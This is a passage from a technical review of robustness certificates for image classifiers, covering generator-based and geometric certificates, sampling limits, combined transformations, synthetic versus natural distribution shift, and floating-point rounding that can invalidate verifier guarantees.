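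Even a well-trained autoencoder reconstructs its input with some error, so the original photograph of the face is generally not on the segment that Mirman and colleagues certify. For the CIFAR-10 corruptions, the closest generated image had a mean squared error of 0.005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is a typical difference of 0.07 per value, or 18 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. Networks often fail under much smaller changes, so the classifier could give a different answer on the real image.

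A certificate can also miss inputs when latent factors are entangled. Suppose a latent direction meant to turn the head also darkens the picture, because many of the side views in the training data were dark. A certificate along that direction covers a turned head in dim light and a frontal view in bright light, but not a turned head in bright light. Entanglement also makes results hard to interpret, as in the moustache test. When the answer for "no beard" changed on about 16 per cent of the segment, the detector may have made a mistake, or the moustache direction may also have added a beard.

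Like the extra images in a relaxation, unrealistic images make the property harder to prove but cannot invalidate a successful proof. Wong and Kolter explain that training does not remove them because a decoder with a small average error can still produce a few terrible images. Similarly, a function can be zero except for a spike of height 100 so narrow that the function's average is below 0.01. At the full radius of their lighting set, an attack found images with dark shadows that hide the objects, and it is unclear what a network should output for them.

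### Checking and repairing the generator

Wu and colleagues suggest that people inspect the counterexamples. If the decoded image looks realistic, the classifier is wrong; otherwise, the generator needs more training data in that part of the latent space. Inspection can expose unrealistic images, but it cannot reveal which real images are missing, because a successful proof produces no counterexample. Wu and colleagues also want people to check the changes that the generator has learned, much as industry verification teams keep revising their specifications with the product team.

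Measuring the error on new pairs addresses missing images directly. If 300 pairs drawn at random all have a generated image within some distance β of the real one, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of such pairs exceed that distance. The verifier would then have to prove the property for every image within β of a generated one. With errors like those on CIFAR-10, β would be far larger than the one-step radius of the competition benchmark mentioned earlier. The final claim would also be probabilistic, even with a deterministic verifier, and would hold only for conditions like those the pairs came from.

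A larger latent radius includes more real images and more unrealistic ones. Wong and Kolter prefer a set that is too large to one that is too small, because a small set understates what the network may encounter. But in their CIFAR-10 results, the certified rate fell to zero well before the radius covered all the corruptions.

To avoid entangled factors, Yuan and colleagues require the latent space to have a property they call independence, which means that moving in one direction changes only one attribute. A generator can learn to separate factors only if they vary separately in its data or some other information distinguishes them. Collecting such data can be expensive, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, because it may require photographing the same street at many times of day.

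Using a formula for the change, where one exists, avoids these problems. Durand and colleagues present their camera-motion method as a way to verify changes of viewpoint without a surrogate network, although it needs a mostly flat scene. Snow, ageing and facial expressions have no comparable formula.

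## What a certificate says about real images

A formula for rotation or brightness describes what a computer does to a stored picture. A certificate proves that, for this stored image, this transformation formula and every parameter value in this box, the network's label does not change. For rotation, Cohen and colleagues write the property as

for every θ from θ₁ to θ₂, f(gₓ(θ)) satisfies P.

Here gₓ(θ) is the image x rotated by θ, f is the network, and P is the property that the correct class has the highest score. The function gₓ fixes the image, the interpolation rule, the padding and the centre of rotation. Any claim about a camera in use needs evidence beyond the certificate.

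### From the tested images to others

A certified rate is an estimate from a sample. With 6-degree boxes, DeepG certified 86 of 100 MNIST digits against rotations of up to 30 degrees. If those digits are a random sample of the digits the network will be used on, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is about 78 to 91 per cent. Two separate samples of 100 would typically differ by about four images by chance, so a lead of a few images over a method tested on other images is weak evidence that a method is better. With 10,000 images, as in Yang and colleagues' tests, the interval is at most about two percentage points wide.

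The interval accounts only for chance in which images were sampled. If the images in use come from a different source, the true rate can lie well outside it. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 78 ordinary classifiers on ImageNetV2, a second test set that Recht and colleagues had collected to reproduce the original ImageNet one. Every classifier was less accurate on the new set. A runway detector tested on pictures of some airports and used at others could face a larger difference between the two sets of images.

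### Whether the correct label survives

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, prove a theorem relating certified rate to accuracy for norm balls, and the argument also works for a parameter box. If the network classifies an image correctly and the image has a certificate, the network's answer stays the same for every parameter value in the box, whether chosen at random or by an attacker. Its accuracy on transformed images is therefore at least the share of such images, as long as the transformations don't change the correct answer.

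Tiny changes to pixel values rarely change an image's correct label, but some other transformations do. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, so a proof that the network still answers "6" after a half turn proves that it misclassifies the rotated image. A blue "keep left" road sign, whose arrow points down and to the left, becomes a "keep right" sign after a quarter turn anticlockwise. A large enough shift moves the object out of the picture.

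The verifier cannot detect any of this, because it only compares the network's answer with the supplied label. People who know the task have to choose the parameter box, and the right box can differ between classes, since an 8, unlike a 6, keeps its label after a half turn.

A certified label can also be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a classifier that returns the same class with a score of 0.75 for every input. It earns a certificate everywhere, although with ten equally common classes it would be right only 10 per cent of the time. On a test set, researchers can exclude wrong predictions from the count, as Yang and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues do, but images from a camera in use come with no labels to check against. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate cannot show whether someone has tampered with an input, and that only the absence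 of a certificate is reliable information. They add that attackers with access to certificates learn where not to search.

Mangal and colleagues defend the use of certificates in deployed systems because a system can check each input as it arrives and, if the check fails, refuse to answer or call a person. This argument is weaker for rotation than for norm balls, because a rotation certificate for the received image does not cover the original image before it was rotated.

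### Several changes at once

A certificate for rotation and another for brightness do not cover an image that is both rotated and brighter. Suppose the network's margin is

1 − 0.08θ − 8b,

where the rotation θ runs from 0 to 10 degrees and the brightness increase b from 0 to 0.1. With no change in brightness, the margin is at least 0.2. With no rotation, it is also at least 0.2, so both certificates are correct. With the largest rotation and the largest brightness increase together, the margin is −0.6. The network is wrong on 28 per cent of all combinations, because the two certificates cover only two edges of the parameter box.

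A single certificate for the whole box covers every combination of changes within it, but it is harder to obtain. DeepG certified 34 per cent of MNIST images for scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness together. Cohen and colleagues state that the mathematics of Super-DeepG allows combinations, but they do not work them out. Real images usually differ in many ways at once, so certificates for single changes do not cover most of the variation a camera records.

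### Resampling a picture and taking a new one

A computer that shifts a stored picture can only use what the picture already contains. Suppose a camera photographs black and white stripes that are each one pixel wide in the image, and every pixel covers half of a black stripe and half of a white one. The stored picture is then uniformly grey. Shifting it by half a pixel leaves it grey, but moving the camera so that the scene shifts by half a pixel lines the pixels up with the stripes and produces a photograph with full contrast. Because no shift of the grey picture produces the striped one, a certificate computed from those shifts does not cover it.

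Interpolation also changes the noise. Sensor noise is largely independent between pixels, so when a pixel of the shifted image is the average of four original pixels, its noise is half as strong. A new photograph, however, has full-strength noise. A certificate can allow for some of this difference if it also lets each pixel vary slightly, as Singh and colleagues' first rotation proofs did.

The light can also change. Rotating a stored picture imitates a camera rolling about its viewing axis, but when an object turns under a fixed lamp, its shading and shadows change. A camera that turns towards a bright window may shorten its exposure and darken everything else. Camera movement also brings new scenery in at the borders, where the program has to fill in pixels. Durand and colleagues found that the choice of padding alone could change the certified rate.

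### Synthetic changes and natural ones

A network that withstands synthetic changes might also do well on natural ones, even though nothing has been proved about them. Taori and colleagues looked for this effect in 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Because more accurate models tend to do better on every test set, Taori and colleagues measured effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on changed images minus the accuracy expected from its score on the standard test set. Robustness to synthetic changes often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. Training on larger and more varied datasets helped most.

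Their video tests come closest to geometric robustness, because neighbouring frames differ by small movements of the camera or the object. They compared accuracy on one frame of each video with accuracy on the worst frame close to it. Models trained against norm-bounded attacks did better than expected on the worst frame, by an average of 6.7 percentage points on one dataset and 4.9 on the other. But this training also lowered overall accuracy, and ResNet-50 models trained this way were 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on the worst frames than they would have been without it.

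Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in a more recent study, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene, and compared each network's score on artificially altered pictures with its score on photographs taken in snow, fog, rain or darkness. A correlation of 1 between the two sets of scores would mean that the synthetic scores predict the real ones perfectly.

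| Synthetic change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 changes | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues say their overall result means that researchers need not collect pictures in the wild, but their figures for fog do not support this. The correlation between scores on synthetic and real fog is 0.349, so the synthetic scores account for only about 12 per cent of the variation in the real ones. The poor match between brightness and night is less surprising, since the synthetic change makes pictures lighter.

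The overall correlation also does not correct for each network's accuracy on unaltered pictures. A network that is better at labelling streets will score higher on both kinds of image. Taori and colleagues corrected for this effect, which may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. They also studied a different task with different kinds of change.

Neither study tests whether the network gives the same label to a certified image and a new photograph of the same scene. Balunović, Batten, Yang, Cohen, Durand and their colleagues did not test this either, because they computed their transformed images from stored ones. Wong and Kolter's lighting experiment used real photographs, but its certificates cover images produced by a learned generator.

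A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could photograph each scene at several measured camera angles, certify the network on one picture per scene, and count how often it errs on the others.

### Rounding errors

The proofs usually treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round the result of nearly every operation. Near one million, the common 32-bit format float32 can store only multiples of 0.0625, so adding 0.3 to a million and then subtracting the million gives 0.3125. Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that such errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantee, and found inputs that did so for two verifiers.

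*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) distinguishes rounding errors in the network from those in the program that checks it. A geometric certificate adds another source of rounding error, because a program also has to compute the bounds on each pixel. Rounding could place a line that should lie below the pixel value slightly above it. Moving every line outwards by a little more than the largest possible rounding error would prevent this.

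Murray tested a certifier that computes in exact arithmetic and has a formal proof of correctness. It certifies an image if the margin exceeds a Lipschitz constant times the allowed distance. Murray found false certificates for all three ordinary networks he tried, but only at distances of about two millionths or less. At the distances researchers normally use, he found none among the test images.

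Murray then altered the MNIST network by adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel out, so the certificates hardly change. In float32, they magnify the rounding errors about a millionfold. The altered network still classified 98.33 per cent of test images correctly, down from 98.40 per cent. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and for 24 of these he found a nearby image that the network classified differently.

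To rule out such failures, Murray computes how far rounding could move the network's scores for any allowed input and requires the margin to be larger by that amount. The table shows how this affects the percentage of images certified. The last column uses a tighter limit on the rounding error, which he gets by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring the difference.

| Dataset | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | Allowing for rounding, with measurements |
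|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

The loss can be much greater for other verifiers. Murray also tested a GPU version of DeepPoly, the verifier that DeepG uses. On CIFAR-10, the share of images both certified and correctly classified fell from 41.3 to 3.0 per cent when he allowed for most of the float32 rounding. With 64-bit arithmetic, neither tool lost any certificates. These tests used norm balls, so the loss for rotations could differ.

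The order of additions can also change the result. In float32, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when calculated from left to right, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that contain sums like these and behave differently depending on the result. On a graphics processor, one such MNIST network classified 98.11 per cent of images correctly when it received them ten at a time, but only 0.11 per cent when it received them one at a time. Each of the ten verifier set-ups they tested, including DeepPoly and three versions of β-CROWN, missed at least two of the hidden behaviours.

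Szász and colleagues designed these networks to deceive, so their results do not show how often rounding changes an ordinary network's answer. Those results and Murray's search together suggest that rounding is a small risk for a network that its users trained themselves, but a serious one for a network from an untrusted supplier. Szász and colleagues note that a proof can cover the deployed network if the precision and the order of operations are fixed and the verifier follows them exactly.

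Another approach is to verify the network as a computer program, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests eight general-purpose program verifiers on 912 problems. In its basic setting, ESBMC solved 162 with no wrong answers and left 750 undecided. CBMC solved as many as 375 but gave 69 wrong answers in the same run.

Ordinary programming errors can also produce false certificates. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), Tobler and colleagues describe a mistake in how an earlier certifier calculated Lipschitz constants. For networks with small weights, this mistake could lead the program to certify images that were not robust. The missing slope term that Durand and colleagues corrected in the piecewise-linear code is the same kind of error.

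### The case for a conditional guarantee

Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that few practitioners use certified defences and that many deploy networks they know to be vulnerable. They still consider certificates worthwhile, mainly because tests against known attacks cannot rule out a better attack. If a network classifies an image correctly at 100 random angles from a 60-degree range, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on less than 3 per cent of the range. That could still be almost 2 degrees, and an attacker needs only one angle at which the network fails. A certificate for the same range guarantees that no such angle exists, numerical error aside.

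They also argue that no one can formally define when two images mean the same thing. If a second network judged the similarity, an attacker could try to fool both. On this view, a precise property that covers only some of the relevant changes is the best available, and a network that fails it is unlikely to be safe under a wider range of changes. The argument supports certificates as a minimum requirement, but it does not show that a network that meets it is safe.

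Geometric certificates have an advantage over norm balls because engineers can relate a geometric certificate's parameters to physical quantities. Durand and colleagues connect camera angles and positions to a system's operational design domain, the conditions in which its makers intend it to work. If a mounting bracket keeps a camera within 1 degree of its intended direction, a yaw range of ±1 degree describes that tolerance. A pixel radius of 1/255 does not correspond to any such specification. Engineers still have to measure the tolerance and check that the scene is flat enough for the formula.

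A failed proof can also be useful. Durand and colleagues say that their low certified rates reveal weaknesses in the benchmark networks, although loose bounds can also lower the rates. If the network misclassifies the image at a counterexample's parameter value, developers can retrain the network or narrow the conditions under which it may be used.

Certificates may also help make a larger system safer. Mangal and colleagues cite research in which more accurate vision networks led to stronger formal guarantees for the machines that used them. In the same research, networks trained for robustness tended to be more accurate on inputs where they were robust. This is a correlation, so a certificate for one image does not prove the network's answer is correct.

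Developers hope to use such proofs in aviation, among other fields. Durand and colleagues cite a 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and 2024 guidance on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Following these recommendations, they chose a low-criticality application, a runway classifier that only informs the pilot, who still decides whether to land. They do not claim that either regulator requires geometric certificates or would accept them as sufficient evidence. Cohen and colleagues, who work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, likewise present their demand for deterministic guarantees as their own, not a regulator's.
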